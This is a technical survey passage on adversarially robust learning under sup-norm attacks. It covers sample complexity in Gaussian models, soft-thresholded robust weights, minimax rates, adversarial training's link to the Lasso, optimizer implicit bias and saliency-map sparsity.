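The L1 bound and the lower bound of √d/log d agree on the robust sample complexity up to logarithmic factors, but the √d in the L1 bound comes from its ordinary term, since its attack term contains no power of d. For example, let every coordinate of θ equal 1 and give every coordinate the weight 1/d. The weights then have L1 norm 1, and the score has mean 1 and standard deviation σ/√d, which is of order d^(−1/4). With W = 1, a fixed margin γ such as (1 − ε)/2 therefore gives a small ramp loss in high dimensions, which leaves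 the complexity term of the guarantee. The ordinary part of that term is proportional to B, the largest input entry. The noise determines the order of B, because the largest of nd Gaussian entries is about σ√(2 log(nd)), which is of order d^(1/4)·√(log(nd)). Keeping the ordinary part small therefore takes on the order of √d examples, times logarithms, while keeping the attack's part small takes only about ε²/γ² examples.

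The ordinary term is far larger than ordinary classification in this model requires, which is only one example, because the margin is fixed. If ‖w‖₁ ≤ W, a score of at least γ rules out every successful attack smaller than γ/W, so keeping the ramp loss low at margin γ under an L1 constraint requires robustness even when ε = 0. The single-example classifier does not meet this requirement. When it is rescaled to an L1 norm of 1, its average score is only about 1.25/σ, which tends to zero as d grows, and its ramp loss at a fixed γ is close to 1.

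The agreement is only in the growth rate. For d = 10,000, σ = 10, ε = 0.5 and γ = 0.25, the complexity term falls to 0.1 only after several hundred million examples, while the sample mean reaches a robust error of 1% with about 70.

### A dense mean without the extra cost

Robust learning does not always need many examples when the mean is dense. Schmidt and colleagues compared the Gaussian model with a binary one, in which every input coordinate is +1 or −1. The typical sign pattern is θ for the class y = +1 and −θ for the other class, and each coordinate matches its class's pattern with probability slightly above one half. If that probability exceeds one half by at least a constant times d^(−1/4), one example is again enough for an ordinary error of 1%.

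When the excess is of that order, linear classifiers still need about √d/log d examples for attacks of comparable size, and no linear classifier is robust to attacks larger than three times the excess. A nonlinear classifier can avoid the problem by first replacing each entry of the input with its sign. An attack with ε < 1 cannot turn a 1 into a negative number, so this step removes the attack completely, and the classifier learned from one example then has a robust error of at most 1%.

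Schmidt and colleagues tested the idea on MNIST, whose pixels are mostly close to black or white. When they replaced a network's first layer with a fixed layer that thresholds the pixels, the network needed significantly fewer training images to reach good robust accuracy. Thresholding made no significant difference on CIFAR-10, whose pixel values are not close to binary. Thresholding acts on the inputs and leaves the weights dense, so the saving comes from the data distribution and not from weight sparsity.

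### The best robust weights

Suppose first that the learner in the Gaussian model knows θ. The best weights maximize the average robust margin for a given length ‖w‖₂. Each coordinate contributes wᵢθᵢ − ε|wᵢ| to the margin. This is largest when wᵢ has the same sign as θᵢ, which makes the contribution |wᵢ|(|θᵢ| − ε). If |θᵢ| is at most ε, the contribution is zero or negative, so the best weight is zero. For the other coordinates, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality shows that the sum of the contributions is largest when |wᵢ| is proportional to |θᵢ| − ε.

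This operation, soft thresholding, moves each coordinate towards zero by ε and sets it to zero if it would cross. For ε = 0.5, the mean (1, 0.6, 0.3) gives the weights (0.5, 0.1, 0). We write η_ε(θ) for the result. The lowest robust error of any linear classifier is then Φ(−‖η_ε(θ)‖₂/σ).

The third coordinate of the example carries information about the label, so the best ordinary classifier uses it. But an attacker can reverse its average contribution, so the best robust classifier ignores it even with unlimited data. The best robust weights are therefore sparse whenever many coordinates of the mean are smaller than the attack size ε. If all coordinates are larger than ε, the best robust weights have no zeros.

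*Provable tradeoffs in adversarially robust classification* (Dobriban, Hassani and colleagues, 2022) proves that soft thresholding gives the best linear rule even when one class is more common. If a fraction π of examples is positive and σ = 1, the rule predicts +1 when x·η_ε(θ) exceeds q/2, where q = log((1 − π)/π). The paper also proves that adversarial training with any strictly decreasing loss finds the same weights, given unlimited data and a classifier without an offset.

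Under a Euclidean attack, the best weight vector points in the direction of θ, and the attack only shortens it. The attack doesn't set any weights to zero, which matches the finding that an L2 constraint already suits Euclidean attacks.

Restricting the comparison to linear rules is unnecessary for two equally common classes. Bhagoji and colleagues proved in 2019 that a linear classifier then has the lowest robust error of all classifiers. Dan, Wei and Ravikumar (2020), in *Sharp Statistical Guarantees for Adversarially Robust Gaussian Classification*, restate their result in a simpler form. For unequal classes, Dobriban and colleagues could prove optimality among all classifiers under a sup-norm attack only when θ has exactly one nonzero coordinate. Let that coordinate be θⱼ > ε. The attacker then gains nothing by changing the other inputs, and the problem reduces to one dimension, where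 sup-norm and Euclidean attacks are the same. The best classifier predicts +1 when

xⱼ(θⱼ − ε) > q/2.

For θⱼ = 2 and 20% positive examples, the cut-off for xⱼ is 0.35 without an attack and 0.69 with ε = 1. When the classes are equally common, the cut-off is 0 in both cases, so an attack smaller than θⱼ does not change the best rule.

### Ten thousand coordinates, dense and sparse

In practice the learner has to estimate θ, and sparsity then matters in a second way. Let θ have k nonzero coordinates, each of size h. Because its length is √d, h = √(d/k). Suppose n is large enough that the noise σ/√n is small compared with h. The average robust margin of the sample mean is then about

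d(1 − ε/h) − 0.8·ε(d − k)σ/√n.

The first term is the margin of the true mean. The second is the damage the attack does through the d − k coordinates whose true mean is zero and whose estimated weights are pure noise. A learner that sets these weights to zero and keeps the other k removes the second term and leaves the first nearly unchanged.

The table gives an example with d = 10,000 and σ = 10. The dense mean has every coordinate equal to 1, and the sparse mean has 100 coordinates equal to 10 and the rest equal to 0. Both have length 100, so the best ordinary classifier has the same error on both. If the attack is half the size of a nonzero coordinate, the best robust error is also the same, about 3 in 10 million. The figures are illustrative rather than proven, because the calculation replaces w·θ and the two norms of w with their averages over training sets.

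| Class mean | ε | Weights | Examples until the average robust margin is positive | Examples until robust error is 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | 0.5 | Sample mean | 19 | 70 |
| Dense | 0.5 | Soft threshold at ε | 16 | 62 |
| Sparse | 5 | Sample mean | 6,200 | 22,000 |
| Sparse | 5 | Soft threshold at ε | 16 | 20 |
| Sparse | 0.5 | Sample mean | 17 | 51 |
| Sparse | 0.5 | Soft threshold at ε | 12 | 30 |
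| Sparse | 0.5 | Soft threshold at 2σ/√n | 2 | 5 |

For the sparse mean and ε = 5, thresholding reduces the number of examples needed for a robust error of 1% from about 22,000 to about 20. At 25 examples, the sample mean has an effective sparsity of about 5,600, because 9,900 small noisy weights dominate its L1 norm. Thresholding lowers the effective sparsity to about 112, close to the true 100.

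Part of that reduction in sample size comes from the size of the attack. The attack on the sparse mean has size 5, ten times that of the attack on the dense mean. If both attacks have size 0.5, the sample mean needs 51 examples for the sparse mean and 70 for the dense mean. So a sparse mean alone only modestly reduces the number of examples needed for robustness when the learner keeps all coordinates. With a threshold of two standard errors, the same learner needs about 5 examples for the sparse mean.

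A threshold of ε removes coordinates that the attacker could reverse, and it is the best choice when the learner knows θ. Removing noise requires a threshold of a few multiples of σ/√n, which depends on the amount of data and not on the attack. Dobriban and colleagues showed that minimizing the average worst-case linear loss on the training data, with ‖w‖₂ ≤ 1, gives exactly the sample mean soft-thresholded at ε. With 20 examples, a threshold of ε = 5 is about 2.2 standard errors, so it also removes most of the noise. A threshold of ε = 0.5 is only about a quarter of a standard error, so most of the noise remains.

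The saving also disappears if the mean is dense. For the dense mean at 70 examples, a threshold of two standard errors would set most of the weights to zero and raise the robust error from 1% to about 10%, because it discards coordinates that carry information. Making up for that loss requires more data.

Thresholding also lowers ordinary error. The sample mean needs about 6 examples for an ordinary error of 1%, whether θ is dense or sparse. On the sparse mean with four examples, a threshold of two standard errors lowers the ordinary error from 2.5% to about 0.1%. Thresholding saves more examples under attack. At ε = 0.5 on the sparse mean, the sample mean needs about eight times as many examples for robust error as for ordinary error, while the thresholded mean needs only about one more.

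The noise level gives a rough rule for other sizes. The largest of d noisy weights is at most about (σ/√n)·√(2 log d), and a threshold can separate signal from noise once this falls below h. That takes about 2σ² log(d)/h² examples, or 2k·log(d)/√d when σ = d^(1/4). For k = 100 and d = 10,000 this is 18, in line with the table. When k is at most √d, the rule gives at most about 2 log d examples, so the factor of √d disappears as long as the attack stays well below h.

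The L1 bound gives the same conclusion up to a logarithmic factor. Weights of 1/k on the k informative coordinates have an L1 norm of 1 and an average score of h, compared with an average score of 1 for the dense mean. The margin γ can therefore be h times as large, which reduces the number of examples by a factor of up to h² = d/k. W is the same for both means, so sparsity helps by increasing the attainable margin.

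### Minimax rates

Schmidt and colleagues' lower bound averages over dense means, because all coordinates of θ are independent normal variables. It does not apply to a learner who knows that θ is sparse. A minimax rate is the lowest worst-case error that any method can guarantee over a given set of problems, so it depends on that set.

Dan and colleagues proved such a rate for Gaussian classes under attack, with any covariance and any attack that a norm limits. They measure the difficulty of a problem by an adversarial signal-to-noise ratio r. For independent noise and a sup-norm attack,

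r = 2‖η_ε(θ)‖₂/σ, and the lowest possible robust error is Φ(−r/2).

They illustrate the measure with two means of length 6, unit noise and ε = 6/√d. One mean has all coordinates equal to 6/√d, and the other has a single nonzero coordinate equal to 6. Without an attack, the best error is about one in a billion for both. Under attack, the first mean has r = 0 because the attacker can erase it, so no classifier has a robust error below 50%. For the second mean, the best robust error is Φ(−6 + 6/√d), which approaches the ordinary error as d grows. More data cannot help with the first mean, so in this example the sparsity of the mean affects the attainable error, not only the number of examples needed.

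For a given r, Dan and colleagues analysed how far a learned classifier's robust error exceeds the lowest possible one. Their method estimates the mean and covariance from the data and then computes the best robust weights as if the estimates were exact. With independent noise of known size, this is soft thresholding of the sample mean at ε. The excess is at most of order

e^(−r²/8) · r · d/n,

and no method can guarantee less than order e^(−(1/8 + o(1))r²)·d/n, where o(1) stands for a quantity that vanishes as r grows. The two expressions agree up to lower-order terms in r.

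The d/n factor is consistent with the √d of Schmidt and colleagues because the goals differ. Schmidt and colleagues aim for a robust error of 1%, which is far above the lowest possible error in their model. The rate of Dan and colleagues measures the excess over that lowest error. When every coordinate of θ is larger than ε and n is large, a short calculation gives an excess of about d/(2n) times the lowest error. In the dense example of the table, the robust error reaches 1% at about 60 to 70 examples, but it takes about 5,000 examples or more to come within a factor of about two of the lowest error, 3 in 10 million.

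Dan and colleagues also point out that the unthresholded sample mean may not approach the best robust classifier, however large n becomes. It converges to θ, while the best weights are η_ε(θ). The two point in the same direction if all nonzero coordinates of θ are equal, as in the table. They point in different directions if, for example, half of 10,000 coordinates equal 1 and the other half equal 0.2, with σ = 10 and ε = 0.5. In that case, with unlimited data, the sample mean has a robust error of about 0.11%, compared with about 0.02% for the soft-thresholded mean.

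Their rate covers all means with a given r, including dense ones, so it doesn't show how much a learner gains from knowing that θ has only k nonzero coordinates. If the learner knew which k coordinates these were, the calculation above, with k in place of d, would give an excess of about k/(2n) times the lowest error. If the learner has to find them, the excess should be somewhat larger, probably by a factor of order log(d/k). A literature search found no published minimax theorem for k-sparse class means under a sup-norm attack on new inputs, though one may exist. *Adversarially Robust Estimate and Risk Analysis in Linear Regression* (2020) notes that the earlier minimax bound for robust classification covers only the dense case. It proves lower bounds for dense and sparse models in regression, and the sparse bound is much smaller.

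Results for sparse Gaussian means without such an attack point in the same direction:

- **Estimating the mean.** *Information theoretic limits of robust sub-Gaussian mean estimation under star-shaped constraints* (2024) gives the lowest guaranteed squared error for a k-sparse mean as σ²k·log(1 + d/(2k))/n, plus a part due to corrupted training examples. The squared error of the sample mean is σ²d/n. For d = 10,000 and k = 100, the first is about 25 times smaller. The adversary in this work tampers with the training data and not with new inputs.
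- **Clustering without labels.** Azizyan, Singh and Wasserman (2013), in *Minimax Theory for High-dimensional Gaussian Mixtures with Sparse Mean Separation*, showed that if two Gaussian clusters differ in only a few coordinates, the number of examples depends only on how many those are and on the distance between the means. A simple, fast method achieves this.
- **Ordinary classification.** *Sparse classification boundaries* (2009) describes when classification with sparse mean differences is possible at all. For moderately sparse differences, a linear classifier already succeeds almost everywhere that any method can.

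The first result is closer to what robustness requires than the second and third, which concern ordinary accuracy. A classifier can have low ordinary error and still have a large L1 norm, as the single-example classifier does. A sparse estimate with a small squared error also has a small L1 error, because the L1 norm of an error vector with m nonzero entries is at most √m times its Euclidean length. An L1 error of a given size changes the average robust margin by at most that size times the sum of ε and the largest entry of θ. A sparse minimax theorem for robust classification could start from this inequality, but the matching lower bound would need a new argument, because the proof by Schmidt and colleagues relies on a dense θ.

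Javanmard and Soltanolkotabi (2022), in *Precise Statistical Analysis of Classification Accuracies for Adversarial Training*, computed the exact limiting accuracy of adversarial training on Gaussian classes when n and d grow in a fixed ratio. Some linear classifier is right on every training example even under attack when n/d is below a threshold, but not when it is above. The threshold depends on the class means, the attack size and the norm that limits the attack. Under sup-norm attacks, adversarial training lowers ordinary accuracy when n/d is below the threshold. When n/d is above it, ordinary accuracy first rises with the attack size used in training and then falls. They leave open which method achieves the best trade-off between ordinary and robust accuracy at a given n/d.

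## How adversarial training and the optimizer produce sparse weights

Training against a sup-norm attack is enough to set some weights to zero, even without an explicit penalty on them. Dobriban and colleagues derived this soft thresholding for a linear loss, but similar zeros appear with other losses.

Regression shows why. The output y is now a number instead of a class, and the model predicts it as w·x. A sup-norm attack of size ε can move the prediction by up to ε‖w‖₁ in either direction, and the attacker moves it away from y. The worst-case squared loss on one example is therefore

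(|y − w·x| + ε‖w‖₁)².

Ribeiro, Zachariah and Schön (2022), in *Surprises in adversarially-trained linear regression*, pointed out that minimizing this loss gives sparse weights, a fact for which they could find no clear earlier reference. Write rᵢ = yᵢ − w·xᵢ for the error on example i. Averaged over the training set, the loss expands to

average of rᵢ² + 2ε‖w‖₁ · (average of |rᵢ|) + ε²‖w‖₁².

### The Lasso and exact zeros

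The Lasso, a standard method for sparse regression, adds a penalty λ‖w‖₁ to the average squared error, and the user chooses λ. The square-root Lasso adds the same penalty to the square root of the average squared error. In adversarial training, the middle term above replaces this penalty, with 2ε times the average absolute error in place of λ, so its strength changes with the fit.

In all three methods, the exact zeros come from the kink of the L1 norm at zero. Moving a weight away from zero raises the norm at a fixed rate, so the weight stays at zero unless the improvement in fit outweighs the added penalty. A Euclidean penalty has no such kink for a single weight, so even a tiny improvement in fit moves the weight. Setting the slope of each objective to zero gives an exact condition, stated here for solutions that do not fit any example perfectly.

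| Method | Quantity minimized | Weight j is zero if |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | average of aᵢ², where aᵢ = \|rᵢ\| + ε‖w‖₁ | \|Σᵢ aᵢ sign(rᵢ)xᵢⱼ\| < ε Σᵢ aᵢ |
| Lasso | average of rᵢ² + λ‖w‖₁ | \|Σᵢ rᵢxᵢⱼ\| < λn/2 |
| Square-root Lasso | √(average of rᵢ²) + λ‖w‖₁ | \|Σᵢ rᵢxᵢⱼ\| < λ√n·‖r‖₂ |

For adversarial training, the condition concerns a weighted average of sign(rᵢ)xᵢⱼ, which measures how strongly coordinate j still predicts the sign of the model's errors. An attacker who shifts coordinate j by ε in every example can create or cancel an average of size ε. A coordinate gets a nonzero weight only if its average has size at least ε.

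The Lasso's condition also depends on the units of the output, unlike those for adversarial training and the square-root Lasso. Multiplying every output by ten makes the errors and weights ten times as large. The conditions for adversarial training and the square-root Lasso still hold with the same ε and λ, but the Lasso needs a λ ten times as large.

*Regularization properties of adversarially-trained linear regression* (Ribeiro, Bach and colleagues, 2023) gives conditions under which adversarial training coincides with the Lasso. All outputs must be positive, every input coordinate must average to zero over the training set, and the weights must be small enough that no prediction exceeds its output. Every error is then positive, and the average absolute error equals the average output for any such weights. This makes the strength of the penalty constant, so the solution is also a Lasso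 solution for some λ. On a dataset of 442 diabetes patients with 10 variables each, the two methods' weights were almost indistinguishable as the penalty or the attack grew.

The Lasso and adversarial training differ when the attack is weak. For a single example with x = 1 and y = 1, the Lasso minimizes (1 − w)² + λ|w|, which gives w = 1 − λ/2, so the weight shrinks gradually as λ grows. Adversarial training minimizes (|1 − w| + ε|w|)², and the best weight is exactly 1 for any ε below 1 and exactly 0 for any ε above 1.

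Ribeiro and colleagues proved that both extremes occur in general. The solution is w = 0 exactly when ε ≥ ‖Xᵀy‖_∞/‖y‖₁, where the rows of X are the training inputs, y is the vector of outputs and ‖·‖_∞ is the largest absolute entry. The other extreme occurs when there are more coordinates than examples, the rows of X are linearly independent and ε is below a second threshold, which can be computed from the data. Adversarial training then returns the weights with the smallest L1 norm among those that fit every training output exactly. The Lasso reaches this solution only in the limit λ → 0. So a model with many coordinates can still fit all the noise in its training outputs when the attack in training is small.

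### An attack size that does not depend on the noise

To say how well adversarial training predicts, one needs a model of the data. Let yᵢ = w*·xᵢ + eᵢ, where w* is the true weight vector and eᵢ is noise. Ribeiro and colleagues proved that if

ε > 3‖Xᵀe‖_∞/‖e‖₁,

then the trained weights ŵ satisfy

‖X(ŵ − w*)‖₂²/n ≤ 8ε‖w*‖₁ · ( ‖e‖₁/n + 10ε‖w*‖₁ ).

The left side is the average squared difference between the learned and the true predictions on the training inputs. The corresponding condition for the Lasso is λ > 3‖Xᵀe‖_∞/n. Doubling the noise doubles this threshold, so a user has to know the noise level to set λ. The threshold for ε doesn't depend on the noise level, because doubling the noise doubles both its numerator and its denominator. The square-root Lasso has the same advantage.

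To estimate the threshold, suppose the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation σ and no input entry exceeds M in absolute value. Each entry of Xᵀe is then Gaussian with a standard deviation of at most Mσ√n, so the largest of the d entries is at most about Mσ√(2n·log d). The denominator ‖e‖₁ is about 0.8σn. The threshold is therefore at most about 5.3·M√(log d/n), which is roughly M/2 for d = 10,000 and n = 1,000.

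With ε of this order, the error bound falls as √(log d/n). Here ε is a tuning parameter that shrinks as n grows. In a robustness specification ε is fixed, so the bound never falls below 80ε²‖w*‖₁². Some error is unavoidable with a fixed ε, because the weights with the lowest worst-case loss generally differ from w*.

In practice the user doesn't observe the noise e. Ribeiro and colleagues used simulated Gaussian noise instead, computed ε from it, and used that ε to predict a trait of wheat plants from their genes. The predictions were about as good as those of a Lasso whose λ was chosen by a full search with five-fold cross-validation. In their other experiments, the training attack size that gave the best results under attack was not always the size of the test attack.

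The bound depends on w* only through its L1 norm and doesn't determine which weights will be zero. Ribeiro and colleagues left that question to later work.

### Faster rates for sparse true weights

Xie and Huo (2024) proved in *High-dimensional (Group) Adversarial Training in Linear Regression* that if only s of the d true weights are nonzero, the error on the training inputs is of order s·log d/n. With a hundred times as many examples, this rate falls by a factor of 100, while √(log d/n) falls by a factor of 10. No method can improve on s·log d/n by more than a logarithmic factor for all s-sparse weight vectors.

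The theorem assumes more coordinates than examples, fixed inputs whose columns have length at most √n, and independent Gaussian noise. The noise level and the Euclidean length of w* must stay bounded, and ε must be between five and six times √(log d/n). The inputs must also satisfy a restricted eigenvalue condition: for some κ > 0,

‖Xv‖₂/√n ≥ κ‖v‖₂

for every vector v that is concentrated on s coordinates, in the sense that the L1 norm of its other entries is at most three times the L1 norm of those s. Without such a condition, two nearly identical input columns could trade weight with each other and the data would barely show it.

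The factor s comes from the same condition. Let v = ŵ − w* be the error in the weights. The penalty limits the prediction error to about εσ times the L1 norm of v on the s coordinates, which is at most εσ√s·‖v‖₂. By the eigenvalue condition, ‖v‖₂ is at most the square root of the prediction error, divided by κ. Solving for the prediction error gives about ε²σ²s/κ², which is the stated rate when ε² is of order log d/n.

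In a simulation with 500 coordinates, eight with nonzero weights, and 50 to 400 examples, Xie and Huo found that the prediction error fell roughly as 1/n. This supports the rate in the proven bound but not its constants. At 400 examples, the bound allows an error thousands of times larger than a model that always predicts zero would make, assuming uncorrelated inputs of typical size 1. If the nonzero weights come in known groups, an attack whose budget applies to whole groups of coordinates gives a smaller bound, and it also gave smaller errors in the simulation.

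These theorems bound the ordinary error of a regression on its training inputs, not the robust error of a classifier or any error on attacked new inputs. The proof by Xie and Huo does show that ‖ŵ‖₁ ≤ 9‖w*‖₁, so an attack of size ε on a new input moves the prediction by at most 9ε‖w*‖₁. This limit doesn't shrink with more data.

### Which weights become zero

Xie and Huo (2025), in *Asymptotic Behavior of Adversarial Training Estimator under ℓ∞-Perturbation*, studied when adversarial training makes weights exactly zero. They kept d fixed, let n grow, and set ε = c/nᵃ for constants c and a. Their analysis covers classification by logistic regression. If a is above 1/2, the attack shrinks so quickly that the limit is the same as for ordinary training. If a = 1/2, weights whose true value is zero are estimated as exactly zero with positive probability. Attacks limited in an Lp norm with p between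 1 and infinity, such as Euclidean attacks, do not have this effect, however fast ε shrinks.

The set of nonzero weights can still be wrong. At a = 1/2, the probability of finding exactly the right set doesn't approach one as n grows. Xie and Huo extend this conclusion to every a, and state that only a = 1/2 produces exact zeros. Both claims look too strong for a below 1/2. Suppose the inputs have mean zero and are independent of each other and of the noise. For a weight whose true value is zero, the weighted average in the zero condition is then of order 1/√n. If ε shrinks more slowly than 1/√n, it eventually exceeds this average, so the weight becomes zero with probability approaching one. The truly nonzero weights stay nonzero because ε still tends to zero, but they have a bias of order ε.

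Xie and Huo's remedy is a two-step method, adaptive adversarial training. The user first trains without an attack to get preliminary weights, then trains against an attacker who may change coordinate j by up to ε divided by the absolute value of its preliminary weight. Coordinates with small preliminary weights thus face a much larger attack, and the penalty pushes their weights to zero. They proved that this method finds the correct set of nonzero weights with probability approaching one for any a between 0 and 1. If a is above 1/2, the nonzero weights also have no bias in the limit.

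The experiments compared the methods on simulated data with ten coordinates, of which three had nonzero weights in linear regression and two in logistic regression. The table gives the Euclidean distance between the learned and the true weights.

| Training | Linear, n = 100 | Linear, n = 1,000 | Logistic, n = 1,000 | Logistic, n = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ε = n^(−1/3) | 0.567 | 0.242 | 0.122 | 0.092 |
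| ε = n^(−1/2) | 0.241 | 0.050 | 0.189 | 0.032 |
| ε = 1/n | 0.090 | 0.030 | 0.316 | 0.082 |
| Adaptive, ε = n^(−2/3) | 0.161 | 0.025 | 0.181 | 0.014 |

The adaptive method had the smallest error at the larger sample size in both problems. In linear regression, ε = n^(−1/2), the rate that produces zeros, always gave less accurate weights than the nearly absent attack ε = 1/n. The adaptive method gives each coordinate its own attack budget, so it no longer trains against a single sup-norm attack. Its weights estimate w* well, but they need not be the most robust.

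### Separable data leave the choice to the optimizer

In classification, the attack places the L1 norm inside the loss. The worst-case logistic loss, for example, is log(1 + exp(−y(w·x) + ε‖w‖₁)). Scaling up any w that has a positive robust margin on every training example drives this loss to zero as the scale grows, so the loss alone doesn't determine which such w training returns. The optimization algorithm does, and researchers call its tendency towards certain solutions its implicit bias.

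In *The Price of Implicit Bias in Adversarially Robust Generalization*, Tsilivis, Frank and colleagues (2024) analysed steepest descent, a family of algorithms that differ in the Lr norm used to measure step length. Each algorithm moves in the direction that lowers the loss fastest for a step of length 1. With the Euclidean norm (r = 2), this is ordinary gradient descent. With the L1 norm (r = 1), only the weight with the largest gradient changes, which gives coordinate descent. With r = ∞, every weight changes by the same amount, in the direction set by the sign of its gradient, which gives sign descent.

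Their Theorem 4.3 concerns the worst-case exponential loss, the sum of exp(−robust margin) over the training examples, and infinitely small steps. If a robust separator exists, the direction of the weights converges to a solution of

minimize ‖w‖ᵣ subject to yᵢ(w·xᵢ) − ε‖w‖₁ ≥ 1 for every training example i.

In the proof, the smallest robust margin is at least log(1/L) because no single term can exceed the total loss L. As the weights move, log(1/L) grows at least m times as fast as the distance they travel in the Lr norm, where m is the largest robust margin that weights of Lr norm 1 can achieve. That distance is at least ‖w − w₀‖ᵣ, where w₀ is the starting point. Because the weights grow without limit, the effect of w₀ on the ratio of the smallest margin to ‖w‖ᵣ vanishes. The ratio therefore approaches m, which it cannot exceed.

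Gradient descent thus converges to the robust separator with the smallest Euclidean norm, and coordinate descent to the one with the smallest L1 norm. A single positive example, x = (1, 0.5), shows the difference:

| Attack size | Gradient descent | Coordinate descent |
|---|---|---|
| ε = 0 | (0.80, 0.40) | (1, 0) |
| ε = 0.2 | (1.10, 0.41) | (1.25, 0) |
| ε = 0.5 | (2, 0) | (2, 0) |

Gradient descent gives weights proportional to the example soft-thresholded at ε. Coordinate descent puts all the weight on the example's largest coordinate, even without an attack. The two methods agree at ε = 0.5.

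For a general training set, Tsilivis and colleagues describe the solution as minimizing ‖w‖ᵣ + μ‖w‖₁ subject to the ordinary constraints yᵢ(w·xᵢ) ≥ 1. The factor μ grows with ε, so a stronger attack makes the L1 norm matter more for every algorithm. At the largest ε for which a robust separator exists, all algorithms find the same direction. The choice of optimizer therefore matters most for attacks of intermediate size.

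### The same functions with different parameters

The architecture can change the solution without changing the algorithm. A diagonal linear network has two parameters, uⱼ and vⱼ, for each input coordinate and outputs

Σⱼ (uⱼ² − vⱼ²)xⱼ.

A linear model with its weights written as wⱼ = uⱼ² − vⱼ² can represent exactly the same functions as an ordinary linear model. Gradient descent on u and v tends to find solutions with a small sum of squared parameters. For a given wⱼ, uⱼ² + vⱼ² is smallest when either uⱼ or vⱼ is zero, and it then equals |wⱼ|. Minimizing the Euclidean norm of the parameters is therefore the same as minimizing the L1 norm of the weights.

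The gradient of the loss for uⱼ also contains the factor 2uⱼ, so parameters near zero change slowly and large parameters outgrow them. Tsilivis and colleagues prove convergence only to a point that satisfies the first-order conditions for a minimum, assuming the loss goes to zero. They expect convergence to the actual minimum but haven't proved it.

They tested these predictions on Gaussian data labeled by a linear rule, comparing gradient descent, coordinate descent and gradient descent on a diagonal network. For each training set, they ran coordinate descent without an attack to find ε*, the largest attack size that some linear classifier could withstand on all training examples. They then trained at attack sizes below ε* and plotted the gap between training and test accuracy against the number of training examples.

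- **Dense rule, dense inputs.** Without an attack, the three methods had similar gaps. In robust training with few examples, the robust gap of gradient descent was more than 20 percentage points larger than that of the other two.
- **Rule with 4 nonzero weights, dense inputs.** Coordinate descent and the diagonal network already had smaller gaps without an attack, and their advantage grew under an attack of ε*/4.
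- **Dense rule, sparse inputs.** Coordinate descent did not beat gradient descent in some of these cases, even under attack. The better norm depends on the sparsity of both the rule and the inputs.

The first result went beyond the theory. Tsilivis and colleagues also derived generalization bounds, which predict roughly equal performance for dense rules and dense inputs under strong attacks. A smaller gap here most likely means a lower robust test error, because below ε* a linear classifier can reach 100% robust training accuracy. The result is therefore more informative than Yin and colleagues' penalty experiment on MNIST, where the training error could rise. But ε* depends on the training set, so the attack can change along the horizontal axis of the plots, and the curves don't show how many examples each method needs to withstand a fixed attack.

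### Optimizers for neural networks

Tsilivis and colleagues compared gradient descent with sign descent on neural networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. They trained the networks on random subsets of the MNIST digits 2 and 7. Without an attack, the choice of optimizer made little difference. At ε = 0.2, both optimizers reached 100% robust training accuracy, but robust test accuracy was 4.11 percentage points higher with sign descent, on average over three random seeds. Gradient descent also showed robust overfitting, in which robust test error rises late in training while training error still falls. Sign descent did not show this.

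This is evidence that the optimizer matters more under attack, but not that sparse weights help. In a linear model, sign descent converges to the robust separator whose largest weight is as small as possible, and such separators tend to be dense. Tsilivis and colleagues didn't determine which property of the trained network caused the difference.

Convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters across the whole image, gave the opposite ranking. On subsets of all ten digits, gradient descent had the higher robust test accuracy, and the difference grew with fewer examples and stronger attacks. Since reparameterizing a linear model can by itself reverse the bias, an optimizer that suits one network may not suit another.

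### Sparse input gradients

A network's input gradient ∇f(x) is the rate at which its output f(x) changes with each coordinate of the input x. A small attack of size ε can change the output by up to about ε‖∇f(x)‖₁, so the gradient, which varies with x, takes the place of the fixed weight vector w in the linear formula. Image researchers display the gradient as a saliency map to show which pixels influence a prediction, and several groups had observed that adversarial training makes these maps sparser.

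Lunk, Garreau and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks*, an October 2026 paper, gave an explanation for two-layer ReLU networks. Their objective has three terms: the ordinary loss, the average amount by which an attacker can push the output towards the wrong class, and weight decay, a penalty on the sum of squared weights. They let the number of examples and the width of the network grow while the attack size and the weight decay shrink at matching rates, for example as n^(−1/3) with a width of n. Some subsequence of the trained networks then converges to a classifier with the lowest possible ordinary risk. Among all such classifiers, the limit has the smallest value of

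average of ‖∇f(x)‖₁ + α·(complexity of f),

where α is the limiting ratio of weight decay to attack size, and the complexity measures how large the weights of a two-layer network must be to represent f. For a linear classifier this sum is ‖w‖₁ + α‖w‖₂, so the L1 norm appears again.

The theorem applies to a variant of adversarial training that matches the standard form only for certain losses, which don't include the usual cross-entropy loss. In tests on CIFAR-10, the variant and the standard form gave very similar results. The theorem also describes the limit as the attack shrinks to zero, and it doesn't give a number of examples for any fixed attack.

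Lunk and colleagues then measured input gradients in larger networks, including an 18-layer one trained on CIFAR-10 with five random seeds and published 50-layer ones trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. Training with sup-norm attacks gave gradients with a smaller average L1 norm and a larger share of entries below a threshold, even when the attacks were small enough to leave ordinary accuracy nearly unchanged. The gradients' Hoyer sparsity, a measure of effective sparsity based on the ratio of the L1 norm to the Euclidean length, rose with the size of the training attack. Neither Euclidean attacks nor stronger weight decay raised it, which suggests that the effect is specific to sup-norm attacks.

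Sparse weights and sparse input gradients don't imply each other. If two active hidden units have input weights (1, 1) and (1, −1) and the output is their sum, the input gradient is (2, 0), although no weight is zero. If each of 784 hidden units instead receives a different pixel of an MNIST image with weight 1, only 0.13% of the first layer's 614,656 weights are nonzero. But when all the units are active and the output is their sum, every entry of the input gradient is 1. The zeros in a weight matrix are also in the same places for every input, whereas the small entries of an input gradient can be in different places for different images.

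## Generalization bounds for sparse neural networks

In a ReLU network, no single weight vector determines how much damage a sup-norm attack does, because units switch on and off as the input changes, and the input gradient and worst perturbation change with them. Consider the network ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) = |x|, and suppose the correct label is +1 and ε = 0.1. The attacker does best by subtracting 0.1 at x = 2 and adding 0.1 at x = −2, and either attack lowers the score by 0.1. At x = 0.05, the best attack moves the input to 0 and lowers the score by only 0.05.

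The proof for linear classifiers relies on the attack lowering every score by the same amount. In a network, the amount differs between examples, and one can choose a network from the class so that these amounts match the coin tosses.

The worst-case loss is also hard to compute. Yin and colleagues point out that even with one hidden layer, computing it requires maximizing a non-concave function, which can have many local maxima. Awasthi and colleagues cite a proof that checking whether a given model is robust at a given input is NP-hard, so no known algorithm does it efficiently in every case.

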